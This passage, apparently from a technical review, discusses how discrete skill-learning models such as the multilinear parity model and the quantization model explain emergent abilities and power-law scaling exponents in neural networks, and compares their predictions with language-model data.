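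So the single-pass network has far more data than it needs and is limited by the number of steps. The number of examples at which a skill appears then depends on the batch size. With batches of 400, the model would need the same number of steps but a tenth of the examples. The two thresholds would meet only at about two examples per batch, where noise would probably make the calculation unreliable. This agrees with the proofs, in which data is the only limit if the number of steps grows somewhat faster than $D\log D$. In a single pass, the number of steps grows only in proportion to $D$.

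The reply can't explain the data experiment. The network in that experiment processed a billion examples, which is about 56,000 passes through a dataset of 17,700, the size at which skill 5 should be complete. If the network still lacks a skill after that many passes, more steps are unlikely to help.

A shortage of training steps is not a plausible explanation for the width experiment's results either, since training lasted 500,000 steps. Skill 5 stayed at zero in all ten runs at width 10, whereas the network with 1,000 hidden units learned it within 30,000 steps. The optimisers differed, however, and a narrow network can get stuck.

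### When larger models train longer

A threshold in size could still be a threshold in time if larger models train for longer, and the solvable model itself recommends that they do. Nam and colleagues define compute as $N \times T$. For a fixed amount of compute, the loss is lowest when training lasts just long enough to learn the rarest skill the model contains. That skill's learning time is proportional to $N^{\alpha+1}$, so

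$$T \propto N^{\alpha+1}$$

One line of the simplified derivation reverses this relation, but the results use the form above. With $\alpha = 0.6$, a model four times as large should train for 9.2 times as many steps.

Suppose one model has 10 skill functions and another has 40. Let the unit of time be how long skill 1 takes to reach half its target. Skill 10 then takes 40 units to get that far and skill 20 takes 121. The small model trains for 20 units and the large one for 184, which follows the relation but stops both rather early. If every skill starts at a ten-thousandth of its target, the basic model gives these strengths:

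| Skill functions | Training time | Skill 10 | Skill 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 1% | 0% |
| 40 | 184 | 100% | 99% |
| 10 | 184 | 100% | 0% |
| 40 | 20 | 1% | 0% |

The third row shows that the small model can learn skill 10 with more training. It can never learn skill 20, which takes both a larger model and more training time, as the last row shows. The first two rows alone would suggest that both skills need the larger model.

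Many language models did not follow this pattern, however. The survey by Wei and colleagues includes model families, such as GPT-3, in which every size was trained on the same number of examples. Longer training therefore can't explain why the larger GPT-3 models could do arithmetic that the smaller ones could not.

If models of different sizes get equal training, a threshold in the solvable model could only come from missing skill functions, because the time needed to learn a skill doesn't depend on model size. Learning time often does vary with size in real networks. For example, *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) compares transformers of four sizes that learn to predict interleaved time series, and the loss of the larger ones fell earlier in training. A small network trained for the same number of steps as a large one might therefore lack an ability only because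 it learns more slowly. To check this, researchers have to vary size and training time separately.

### Does the loss matter more than the size?

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). They tested each model about every 43 billion tokens and plotted its performance on 12 sets of questions against its training loss. The points for all three sizes fell on the same curves.

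Performance improved steadily on eight of the sets as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam and two versions of a set of school maths problems), models of every size stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2. Du and colleagues also trained 28 models of 300 million to 6 billion parameters on at most 500 billion tokens, and these stayed close to chance on the same four sets. The threshold on the two exams remained when they measured the probability the models gave to the correct answer, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause it.

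These results favour the reply. For a fixed number of training tokens, Du and colleagues write the loss as $L(N) = L_\infty + (N_0/N)^{\alpha_N}$, where $L_\infty$ is the loss that remains however large the model is, and $N_0$ and $\alpha_N$ are fitted constants. If an ability appears when the loss falls below $\eta$ (here a threshold, not the learning rate), the smallest model that has it is of size

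$$N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha_N}$$

With more training tokens, smaller models can reach the same loss, so this size threshold moves down. It won't necessarily disappear, because a small model's loss may level off above $\eta$.

The solvable model predicts something similar for time and size, but not for data. In the five-skill problem, a total loss of 2.65 can result from a narrow network, a short training run or a small dataset. The extended versions of the model, with the recalculated data formula, give these strengths:

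| What limits learning | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Skill 3 | Skill 4 | Skill 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hidden units | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2,420 training steps | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2,850 training examples | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

A narrow network and a short training run leave nearly the same skills missing, so the loss is a good guide to what the model can do in both cases. A small dataset instead leaves every skill but the first partly learned. One could check this in language models by training some repeatedly on small datasets and comparing them with others that have the same loss on new text. Training loss would not work for this comparison because it can keep falling after the loss on new data starts to rise, as it did in the time-series experiment.

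Some evidence also counts against treating model size as just a matter of training time. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports tests on saved checkpoints of two OLMo-2 language models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. The prompts paired items with labels, and one test was whether a model withheld a label when no label in the prompt occurred twice. The larger model mostly did this at its first checkpoint, after 42 billion tokens. The smaller one began to do it between 315 and 839 billion tokens. Comparing the two at 300 billion tokens would have shown a size threshold, which then disappeared with more training.

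More training did not remove the threshold for another behaviour, retrieving a label by the class of its item. The larger model could do this by 630 billion tokens, with an accuracy of 0.67, but the smaller one still could not after 4 trillion. At those points the two had used about the same compute, measured as parameters times tokens, so a shortage of compute doesn't explain the difference either.

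This result covers a single behaviour, with thirty prompts per condition and only a few checkpoints, and the smaller model might have learned it with more training. Comparisons over shorter training runs are even less able to rule that out. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) covers models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters, with about 20 checkpoints each, but only for the first trillion tokens. A small model that lacks an ability at that point could be too small to learn it or could need more training.

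## How can many sudden steps add up to a smooth loss curve?

The five-skill problem has too few skills to produce a smooth loss curve. Learning skill 1 alone cuts the total loss by more than half, which is easy to see on a plot. With hundreds of skills of unequal frequency, most of the drops are too small to see, and how fast the total loss falls depends on the distribution of frequencies. Michaud and colleagues built their theory of scaling laws on this idea. They called it the quantization model because it treats knowledge as made of indivisible units, or quanta, which correspond to the skills in the parity problem.

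### Counting the missing skills

The quantization model makes three assumptions. First, a prediction problem consists of separate skills, each of which a network either has or lacks. Second, some skills reduce the loss more than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first, so performance depends only on how many skills a network has. Third, the skills' frequencies follow the same power law as in the parity problem, $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. Michaud and colleagues offer these as conjectures about natural data such as text and do not derive them from the equations of training.

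Suppose that learning a skill always removes the same amount of loss from the examples that need it. After $n$ skills, the remaining loss is proportional to the combined frequency of all the others:

$$L_n - L_\infty \;\propto\; \sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \;\approx\; \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the loss of a network that has every skill. For $\alpha = 0.6$, about 18% of the avoidable loss is left after the network has learned 10 skills, 4.6% after 100 and 1.2% after 1,000.

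Each skill still produces a step, but the steps shrink even relative to the remaining loss. Learning skill $k$ removes about $\alpha/k$ of that loss, which is 6% for skill 10 and 0.6% for skill 100. So on logarithmic axes, the curve soon looks like a straight line.

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) had already worked out a version for data alone. Hutter's learner memorises its training set and answers correctly only if the same item occurred there, so its expected error after $D$ examples is $\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^D$. If the item frequencies $p_k$ follow a power law, this error falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. One example of an item is enough for this learner, as it is for the basic model of Nam and colleagues. Michaud and colleagues require more examples per skill, which makes the curve depend less on chance, and they extend the argument to training time and network size.

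### Deriving the exponents

Nam and colleagues get the same exponents from their multilinear model, but they derive the growth of each skill from an equation instead of assuming it. When parameters are the limit, the earlier calculation still applies, because a model with $N$ skill functions lacks every skill after the $N$th. Its loss therefore falls as $N^{-\alpha}$.

For training time, the important fact is that the loss on skill $k$ depends on time only through $p_k T$. Let $\ell(k^{-(\alpha+1)}T)$ stand for that loss, with the learning rate and other constants absorbed into $\ell$. If there are many skills, an integral can replace the sum over them:

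$$L(T) \approx A\int_1^\infty k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,\ell\!\left(k^{-(\alpha+1)}T\right)dk$$

where $A$ makes the frequencies add up to 1. Measuring each skill's rank relative to how far training has got, with $k = u\,T^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, turns this into

$$L(T) \approx A\,T^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}\int_0^\infty u^{-(\alpha+1)}\,\ell\!\left(u^{-(\alpha+1)}\right)du$$

The remaining integral is a constant. The shape of each skill's learning curve affects its value but not the exponent, which is why the linear model has the same exponents.

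The argument for data is nearly identical. A dataset of $D$ examples contains no examples of skill $k$ with probability $(1-p_k)^D$, or about $e^{-p_kD}$ for a rare skill. The loss on a skill therefore depends only on $p_kD$, and the exponent is again $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$. If every skill needs 800 examples instead of one, the curve shifts towards larger datasets but eventually has the same slope.

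For compute, $C = N \times T$, the loss is roughly the sum of a term for time and a term for size:

$$L \approx T^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)} + N^{-\alpha}$$

The best split of a fixed budget keeps the two terms in proportion, which gives the relation $T \propto N^{\alpha+1}$ from the previous section. Compute is then proportional to $N^{\alpha+2}$, and the loss falls as $C^{-\alpha/(\alpha+2)}$.

For $\alpha = 0.6$, the results are as follows, where $\gg$ means "much larger than" and $\epsilon$ is any small positive number:

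| What limits learning | Loss falls as | Exponent at $\alpha = 0.6$ | Loss left after a tenfold increase | Conditions in the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | $T^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$ | 0.375 | 42% | $N^{\alpha+1} \gg T$; $D \gg NT^2$ and $T^3$ |
| Dataset size | $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$ | 0.375 | 42% | $N^{\alpha+1} \gg D$; $T \gg D(\log D)^{1+\epsilon}$ |
| Parameters | $N^{-\alpha}$ | 0.6 | 25% | $T \gg N^{\alpha+1}$; $D \gg T^3$ |
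| Compute | $C^{-\alpha/(\alpha+2)}$ | 0.23 | 59% | $T \approx N^{\alpha+1}$; $D \gg T^3$ |

The conditions ensure that the other resources are plentiful enough to ignore. The proof works when $D$ far exceeds $T^3$, which is a very strict condition, but the exponents may hold more widely.

### When the skills run out

The derivation for training time assumes infinitely many skills. In a simulation with 50,000 skill functions and $\alpha = 0.1$, Nam and colleagues found that the loss fell faster than the power law predicts.

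With such a small $\alpha$, the frequencies fall so slowly that rare skills matter a great deal. In an endless list, the skills beyond the 50,000th would account for about a third of the initial loss. The simulation leaves them out, so its loss heads towards zero while the ideal curve is still high. Nam and colleagues correct for this by adding back the missing part, $L_C \approx S^2AN^{-\alpha}/(2\alpha)$. It is then $L + L_C$, not $L$, that follows the power law:

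$$\frac{dL}{dT} \approx -\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+1}\cdot\frac{L + L_C}{T}$$

The predicted exponent for $\alpha = 0.1$ is 0.09, but by the time the loss has halved, the corrected slope is about twice that, 0.18. For $\alpha = 0.6$, the same correction is initially about 0.1% of the loss and makes no visible difference until the loss is very small.

### The exponents on 500 parity tasks

Michaud and colleagues ran their experiment with 500 parity tasks, 100 task bits and $\alpha = 0.4$. They trained networks of 10 to 500 hidden units on new examples, and others on fixed datasets of 10,000 to 5 million examples. The total loss approximately followed a power law in each resource, and the networks learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency.

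The slopes fit less well. The loss should have fallen as a power law in training steps, with an exponent of $0.4/1.4 = 0.29$, but the measured exponent was about 0.45. Rare tasks took less time than expected, with learning times proportional to $p_k^{-0.81}$ instead of $p_k^{-1}$. The optimiser may be the cause, because the networks were trained with Adam, which shortened the delay for the rare task in the two-task experiment described earlier.

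The shorter learning times can't explain the whole difference, though, because on their own they would raise the exponent only to $0.4/(0.81 \times 1.4) = 0.35$. The rest may come from the limited number of tasks, since a list of 500 with $\alpha = 0.4$ runs out early enough to steepen the curve as just described.

The parameter exponent also differed from $\alpha$, being too low when $\alpha$ was small and too high when $\alpha$ was large. With fixed datasets and small $\alpha$, the loss fell faster than predicted, but the number of tasks learned still grew roughly as $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ when Michaud and colleagues continued training past the point of lowest test loss. The number of tasks learned therefore supports the theory better than the slope of the loss does.

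### Do the exponents of language models fit?

Nobody knows $\alpha$ for natural text, but the theory can be tested without it. If the parameter exponent is $\alpha_N = \alpha$ and the data exponent is $\alpha_D = \alpha/(\alpha+1)$, then

$$\alpha_D = \frac{\alpha_N}{\alpha_N + 1}$$

The data exponent must therefore always be the smaller of the two. The exponent for training steps should equal the data exponent.

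Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of the Pythia models, a family of language models that EleutherAI trained on the same text. The six smaller models gave a parameter exponent of 0.083, but the largest did not fit the trend. From 0.083, the relation predicts an exponent of 0.077 for training steps, but the measured values were between 0.037 and 0.06, so the loss fell more slowly than predicted. On parity, it fell faster than predicted.

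Michaud and colleagues also compared exponents from earlier studies of other models. Most of the points from one large study had a smaller data exponent than parameter exponent, as their theory predicts, but they judged the evidence as a whole too messy to support or contradict the theory.

One of those earlier studies was the paper on DeepMind's Chinchilla model, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues. Its fitted formula has exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. The relation predicts 0.25 for data, which is reasonably close. But in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed the results from the published plots, refitted the same formula and got about 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data. The relation fails on this re-analysis, because it predicts 0.26 for data and no value of $\alpha$ could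 make the data exponent the larger one.

This failure is weaker evidence against discrete skills than it seems, because the prediction also missed on parity, where the skills are separate by construction. The measured exponent for training steps there was 0.45, well above both the predicted 0.29 and $\alpha$. The relation depends on extra assumptions, such as learning times proportional to $1/p_k$ and an equal number of parameters for every skill. Michaud and colleagues also point out that larger networks learn more from the same data in practice, while their theory assumes that size only adds room for more skills.

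The fitted values of $\alpha$ differ greatly, with 0.34 for Chinchilla and 0.083 for Pythia. The Chinchilla formula includes a constant for the loss that no model can avoid. The Pythia exponent is probably much lower because the power law was fitted to the whole loss, although the theory concerns only the avoidable part. To halve its avoidable loss, a model has to learn about 8 times as many skills if $\alpha = 0.34$ and about 4,200 times as many if $\alpha = 0.083$.

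### Looking for skills inside a language model

A more direct test is to find the skills and count how often each occurs. Michaud and colleagues tried this with the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters, not counting those that convert between tokens and internal vectors. They chose 10,000 tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently. For each token, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, and they grouped tokens with similar gradients. If the model uses the same mechanism for two predictions, the same parameters should affect both.

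Many of the 400 groups made sense. One contained numbers that continued a sequence, so the same rule predicted different tokens. Most groups consisted largely of a single token, and in most of these the model had to predict that token for the same reason each time.

If the groups are skills, their sizes should fall with rank at a slope of $-(\alpha+1)$. Michaud and colleagues expected $-1.08$ from their own parameter exponent and measured about $-1.24$ for ranks 100 to 1,000. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so they regard the result as compatible with the theory, but it would also be compatible with the $-1.34$ that follows from the Chinchilla exponent. When they applied the method to a parity network whose true slope was $-1.4$, they got about $-1.1$. With an error that large, we can't use the method to determine which exponent is right, or whether the groups are the units in which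 the model learned.

The losses on individual tokens are harder to reconcile with the simple theory. As model size grew, the loss on some tokens dropped at one size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting each of these latter tokens takes several skills. They call such tokens polygenic, by analogy with traits that depend on many genes. They acknowledge that it might be simpler to assume the underlying learning is gradual.

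### Theories in which the network has to find the skills

So far the skills have been given in advance, either as an assumption or as built-in functions. In two newer theories, the learner has to discover them.

Ren and colleagues derived the transition times mentioned earlier for a two-layer network that learns to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. Each teacher neuron responds to one direction in the input, and the $p$th neuron has a weight proportional to $p^{-\beta}$. The learner's neurons start in random directions. Several may drift towards the same teacher neuron, and they all affect one another through the shared loss, so the teacher's directions might not be learned independently. Ren and colleagues show that they approximately are, because once the learner has matched a teacher neuron, that neuron no longer contributes to the error.

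As the number of inputs grows, the transition for each direction becomes short compared with the wait before it, making the step more abrupt than is usual for a product of two parameters. The time to learn the $p$th neuron is roughly proportional to $p^\beta$, although a learner neuron that happens to start close to its target reaches it sooner.

To compare this with the parity model, we can match the share of the loss that each skill accounts for. A missing teacher neuron adds a loss proportional to the square of its weight, $p^{-2\beta}$, so the match is $2\beta = \alpha + 1$. The exponent for width is then $\alpha$, as before, but the exponent for time is

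$$\frac{2\beta - 1}{\beta} = \frac{2\alpha}{\alpha+1}$$

This time exponent is twice the parity model's, or 0.75 instead of 0.375 at $\alpha = 0.6$. A parity skill that accounts for a hundredth as much loss as another is a hundred times rarer and takes a hundred times as long to learn. A teacher neuron that accounts for a hundredth as much loss as another has a tenth of the weight and is active in every example, so it takes only ten times as long. The time exponent therefore depends on whether skills differ in how often they occur or in how much they change the output.

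The proof needs Gaussian inputs, perpendicular teacher directions and an activation function that makes every direction hard to find. The last condition guarantees a long plateau, so the theory does not show that plateaus arise for easier targets.

Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery*, study a target with more layers and vary the amount of data. The target first computes hidden features, each a random mixture of products of $q$ inputs. It then squares the features and adds them up, giving the $i$-th feature a weight of size proportional to $i^{-\gamma}$.

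Their learner builds a large matrix that records how the output varies with pairs of these products, and takes the matrix's leading eigenvectors as estimates of the features. Feature $i$ has a strength proportional to $i^{-\gamma}$ in this matrix, while the noise from having only $n$ examples of $d$ inputs has a size of about $\sqrt{d^q/n}$. The feature stands out once

$$n \gtrsim \text{constant} \times d^q\, i^{2\gamma}$$

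With too few examples, noise hides a feature, much as it hid weak modes in the linear networks of Lampinen and Ganguli. For $\gamma = 0.8$, learning the tenth feature takes about 40 times as many examples as learning the first.

The error then comes from the features that are still hidden, and for $\gamma > 1/2$ it falls as $(n/d^q)^{-1+1/(2\gamma)}$. If we again match the shares of the loss by setting $2\gamma = \alpha+1$, the exponent is $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$, the same as the data exponent for parity. The exponents agree because in both cases the number of examples needed is inversely proportional to a skill's share of the loss.

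In simulations, the learner recovered the features in the predicted order, but with 400 inputs recovery rose gradually instead of jumping at sharp thresholds. The simulations that tracked individual features used $\gamma = 0.4$. The power law needs a larger $\gamma$, so these simulations support the order of recovery but not the power law. Wortsman Zurich and colleagues prove the power law only when the final output is a linear function of the weighted sum, and conjecture that it holds more generally. Their learner must still find the features, but it knows the layout of the target and estimates one layer at a time, which gives it much more help than a network gets in ordinary training.

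*Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (2026) also attributes plateaus, the successive appearance of features and power-law loss in a two-layer network to a single mechanism. Sharp steps can therefore add up to a smooth loss curve without built-in skill functions, although all of these theories assume a target whose parts have power-law strengths.

### How much can a smooth curve reveal?

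A power law in the total loss is poor evidence that learning happens in steps, because gradual learning of each skill gives the same exponents. It also isn't firm evidence that frequencies follow a power law. Hutter showed that if frequencies fall exponentially with rank, his learner's error still follows a power law, with an exponent of 1. An exponent below 1, as in language models, is evidence against exponential frequencies, but only for a learner like his.

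Sharp steps also don't always add up to a power law. If a learner memorises a fixed number of equally frequent items, its error falls exponentially. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes data generated by several levels of rules, for which the total error follows an S-shaped curve. How widely the frequencies vary and how skills depend on one another both affect whether the steps blend together.

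A smooth loss curve puts an upper limit on the size of any one step. If someone can measure the loss to within 1%, a sudden change that removes more than 1% of the avoidable loss should be visible. The steps fall below that limit after about skill 60 with $\alpha = 0.6$, and after about skill 8 with the Pythia exponent of 0.083. Thousands of later changes, whether abrupt or gradual, could follow without any one of them being visible in the total loss.

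To tell whether a smooth loss curve is made up of sudden steps or gradual improvements, researchers need to measure individual skills separately and repeat the training. Michaud and colleagues had only one run at each model size, so some of the sharp drops they saw on single tokens could be noise. Averaging over many runs can also hide real jumps, because the loss on a token may fall suddenly at a different size in each run. Researchers therefore need to check whether intermediate values are common or rare in the individual runs.

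## Do nonlinear networks learn this way when the skills are not built in?

The main objection to the solvable model is that its skill functions are built in, and learning those functions may be the hardest part. In the model, a parity of 16 bits is as easy to learn as a parity of three. Both functions take the values +1 and −1 and each has its own pair of parameters, so they follow the same learning curve if the two skills are equally frequent. In a real network, the longer parity is far harder to learn.

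### What the search costs

With 32 bits, there are 4,960 possible sets of three relevant bits, 35,960 of four and 201,376 of five. Barak and colleagues found that the training time of real networks grows in a similar way, as $n^{O(k)}$, where $n$ is the number of bits and the exponent grows in proportion to the number of relevant bits $k$. A similar theoretical limit applies to any method that learns only from noisy averages over the data, as gradient descent does, so better settings are unlikely to help much.

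Networks don't test the sets one by one, though. If we write the bits as +1 and −1, the parity is their product. The slope for a neuron's weight on one bit depends on the average of that bit times the answer, over the inputs that switch the neuron on. Multiplying the answer by a relevant bit cancels that bit and leaves a parity of $k-1$ bits, while multiplying it by an irrelevant bit gives a parity of $k+1$ bits. Whether a neuron is on usually correlates only weakly with any parity, and more weakly with longer ones, so the weights on relevant bits get a slightly stronger push.

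Barak and colleagues traced the hidden progress described earlier to this small difference, which gradient descent amplifies step by step. They also detected this progress by measuring how far the weights had moved from their starting values. This distance grew while the loss was still flat.

For a typical neuron, the useful correlation is about $n^{-(k-1)/2}$ in size. Detecting a correlation of size $c$ among random variations takes about $1/c^2$ examples, so detecting this one takes about $n^{k-1}$. With 32 bits, each additional relevant bit should make the search roughly 32 times as long.

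### A product that finds its own bits

Barak and colleagues also analysed a network that has to find the relevant bits but is simple enough to solve. It multiplies several weighted sums together, each over its own block of bits. For example, with three blocks of 100 bits and one relevant bit in each, the network has 300 weights, no built-in skills and a million possible triples. Its output is linear in each block's weights when the other blocks' weights are fixed, so it is also a multilinear model.

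To keep the calculation short, let every weight start at 1, and let training increase the average product of the output and the correct answer. Only the three relevant weights affect this average, so the other 297 don't move. Each relevant weight $u$ grows at a speed equal to the product of the other two:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = u^2, \qquad u(t) = \frac{1}{1-t}$$

The 99 irrelevant bits in each block add noise with a standard deviation of about 10. The network's answers are therefore little better than guesses until the relevant weights approach that size:

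| Training time | Relevant weights | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 49.8% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 47% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 34% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0% |

Halfway through, the relevant weights have doubled, but the error has hardly changed. Barak and colleagues prove that networks of this type have such a plateau, and that the plateau takes up a larger share of training as the blocks get longer.

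So the feedback between multiplied parameters can let a network find a skill as well as strengthen one. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because the network's layout assumes that each block has exactly one relevant bit, which is a large hint. Success also depends on the starting weights. If one of the three relevant weights started at −1 in this calculation, all three would shrink towards zero and the network would never learn the task.

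### What a ReLU neuron adds to the product

An ordinary ReLU network has no such blocks, but each of its neurons contains a similar product. A neuron with incoming weights $w$ and outgoing weight $a$ contributes $a\,\sigma(w\cdot x)$ to the output. If we split $w$ into its length $\rho$ and its direction $u$, this becomes

$$a\,\sigma(w\cdot x) = a\,\rho\;\sigma(u\cdot x)$$

The factor $a\rho$ is a product of two parameters, like $a_k b_k$ in the solvable model. The function $\sigma(u\cdot x)$ takes the place of the built-in skill, but it changes whenever training turns the direction $u$. While the network's total output is still small, gradient flow gives

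$$\frac{da}{dt} = \eta\,\rho\,C(u), \qquad \frac{d\rho}{dt} = \eta\,a\,C(u), \qquad C(u) = \mathbb{E}\big[f^*(x)\,\sigma(u\cdot x)\big]$$

In the neuron, if $a$ and $\rho$ start out equal, their product grows at the exponential rate $2\eta\,C(u)$, which increases as training turns $u$ towards the relevant bits. The corresponding rate in the solvable model, $2\eta\,p_k S$, is constant.

We can calculate this effect for a single three-bit task among 32 bits. Suppose a neuron gives half the bits a weight of +1 and the other half −1, with an added constant of 2. The size of its $C$ is about $0.0006\,S$, so its product initially grows about 1,600 times more slowly than a built-in skill. The first neuron of the small hand-built network described earlier gives the irrelevant bits no weight and has a $C$ of about $0.07\,S$. Its product still grows 14 times more slowly than a built-in skill, because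 one neuron alone approximates parity poorly.

Nam and colleagues fitted a slowdown of 22, which lies between these two values. The comparison is rough because the fitted value depends on the assumed starting strength, but it suggests that the constant averages a growth rate that may increase a hundredfold during the wait.

### The reply from separate time scales

Nam and colleagues reply that the network also discovers skills in stages. Parameters change much faster when they are useful for a frequent skill than for a rare one, so the network finds the two skills at different times and with little interference. It repeats the same process for each skill, and only the time, data or width it needs differs. They call this speculation and leave a more concrete account to future work.

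In their position paper a year later, Nam and colleagues present the same idea more confidently, no longer calling it speculation. They add no new evidence; the passage is labeled "Intuition" and refers back to the earlier appendix.

The reply addresses interference between skills but not how hard each skill is to find, which can also change the order of learning. Suppose the more frequent of two skills depended on four bits and the rarer one on three. By the estimate above, the network would probably learn the rarer skill first unless the four-bit skill was more than about 32 times as frequent. In the solvable model, the more frequent skill would always come first. An experiment that mixed parities of different lengths would be a much stronger test of the reply than one in which every task has three relevant bits.

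### The case for solving linear models first

In their position paper, Nam and colleagues say researchers should study the multiplication between layers "until its limits are fully explored" before turning to nonlinear activations. They argue that a solvable model can show whether a puzzling behaviour comes from the layers alone. They apply the feedback principle to several behaviours besides emergence.

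One of these is neural collapse, in which a classifier's last hidden layer ends up representing all the examples of a class in nearly the same way. In ResNet18, an image classifier trained on ten classes of small photographs, the representations converge to ten directions, although the layer has room for many more. In the linear explanation, the correct answers form a matrix of rank ten. With small starting weights, the two layers being multiplied keep the same rank, so the features also end up with rank ten. This correctly predicts the number of directions, but not when they form. Nam and colleagues describe their derivation as non-rigorous and expect it to hold only approximately in nonlinear networks.

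Another is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it can solve new ones. On the feedback account, the network fits the examples in the lazy regime and only later moves into the rich regime. Making the starting weights small relative to the target should therefore remove the delay. Nam and colleagues reproduce results from Kumar and colleagues (2024) in which scaling down the output removed the delay, both in a two-layer network classifying handwritten digits and in a one-layer transformer doing modular addition.

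These experiments are better evidence than a similar-looking curve, because the researchers changed the proposed cause and the delay disappeared in nonlinear networks. But the prediction covered only the direction of the effect, not its size. The delay in grokking also differs from the one in the parity experiment. Smaller starting weights shorten the delay in grokking but lengthen it in the solvable model. The two results are compatible, because the parity network in the training-time experiment was trained on new examples at every step and had no fixed training set to memorise. The grokking results therefore don't confirm the explanation of when parity skills appear.

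In their position paper, Nam and colleagues concede that nobody uses these models in practice, because networks without nonlinear activations can represent too little, and that explaining some phenomena may require nonlinearity. But they argue that the limits of simple models remain unclear, since researchers once thought grokking depended on its tasks being complicated.

They also suggest treating the nonlinearity of ReLU as a small correction to a linear model. This looks unpromising for parity on raw bits, because the linear model has no signal to learn from, so all the learning would have to come from the correction.

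### Plateaus in nonlinear networks

Many networks show repeated plateaus and sudden drops in loss, a pattern called saddle-to-saddle learning. Jacot and colleagues studied it in deep linear networks with very small starting weights. The name comes from saddle points, which the solvable model has wherever some skills are complete and the parameters of the others are exactly zero. With five skills there are 31 such points. Training from small weights slows down each time it passes near one where only the most frequent skills are complete. With a single weight per skill, the model has no saddle points, because the slope is zero only when every skill is complete.

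ReLU networks have such points for the same reason. Suppose a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. A small change to an outgoing weight has no effect because the neuron outputs zero, and a small change to an incoming weight has no effect because the outgoing weights are zero. Any stopping point of a small network therefore becomes a stopping point of a larger one when we add such neurons.

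This argument explains why plateaus can exist in nonlinear networks, but not how long they last. Their length depends on how quickly a neuron turns towards a useful direction. Until someone calculates it, a series of plateaus only resembles what the linear theory predicts. The position paper does not calculate it for nonlinear networks. The paper also mentions similar models of attention and of self-supervised learning, in which a network learns without labelled answers, but it does not show predicted curves alongside measured ones for either.

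### A quantitative match on a two-bit parity

Jarvis and colleagues compare calculated curves with a ReLU network. They use gated linear networks, in which switches turn parts of the network on or off for each input. With the switches fixed, each pathway is linear and often solvable. If the switches match the on and off states of a ReLU network's neurons, the two networks have the same output.

Their first task has four examples, each with three inputs. The first two inputs are +1 or −1, and the answer is their parity (XOR). The third input is $+\Delta$ when the answer is +1 and $-\Delta$ when it is −1. A network can solve the task either by using the third input alone or by learning the parity of the first two.

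Jarvis and colleagues solved one gated network for each strategy. The first has a pathway for the positive examples and another for the negative ones. The second has a separate pathway for each of the four examples. A pathway learns at a speed proportional to the correlation between its inputs and the answers. We can calculate these correlations from the four examples:

$$\text{two pathways: } \frac{\Delta}{2}, \qquad \text{four pathways: } \frac{\sqrt{2+\Delta^2}}{4}$$

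The two are equal at $\Delta = \sqrt{2/3} \approx 0.82$, the crossover point that Jarvis and colleagues report. For $\Delta = 1$, the two-pathway strategy is faster, at 0.50 against 0.43. For $\Delta = 0.5$, the four-pathway strategy is faster, at 0.375 against 0.25, even though the third input would still be enough to solve the task.

They then trained a ReLU network with 128 hidden units and very small starting weights. For every value of $\Delta$ they tried, its loss closely followed the calculated curve of whichever gated network learned faster. The calculation thus quantitatively predicts a nonlinear network's whole learning curve, on a task that includes a parity nobody built in as a finished function.

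However, the search was very small. The task has no irrelevant bits, and Jarvis and colleagues chose the two sets of switches by thinking about it. For a harder problem, they suggest finding the switches by clustering the activity of a trained ReLU network. The calculation then describes how that network learned, but it needs information from the trained network. With 32 bits and an unknown triple, choosing the right switches would again mean solving the search problem.

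### The activation can change the result

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, measured how a linear theory fails when they add nonlinear activations. They studied whether a network represents a concept in the same way in different contexts, not when it acquires a skill. Each input has a shape (square or circle) and a colour (red or blue). For each colour, they took the difference between the network's average internal responses to squares and to circles. They then measured how similar the two differences were, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions.

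Suppose the correct outputs depend on shape and colour separately, with no part that depends on their combination. The linear theory then predicts a final similarity of 1, whatever the inputs look like. For very wide two-layer ReLU networks, Yang and colleagues derive that the similarity reaches 1 only if the inputs vary no more with the combination of shape and colour than with shape alone. If they vary about 3.5 times as much, their formula gives a similarity of 0, which approaches −1 as the ratio grows. Networks with the smooth erf activation stay close to the linear theory under suitable settings.

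Yang and colleagues also trained small image networks, with 20 random starts per setting. Greater depth and smaller starting weights had the effects that the linear theory predicts, but Yang and colleagues claim only qualitative agreement. A linear theory can correctly predict the direction of several effects and still be completely wrong about where training ends. This is a reason for caution about the parity model, because its main experiments use ReLU activations.

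### Skills that depend on other skills

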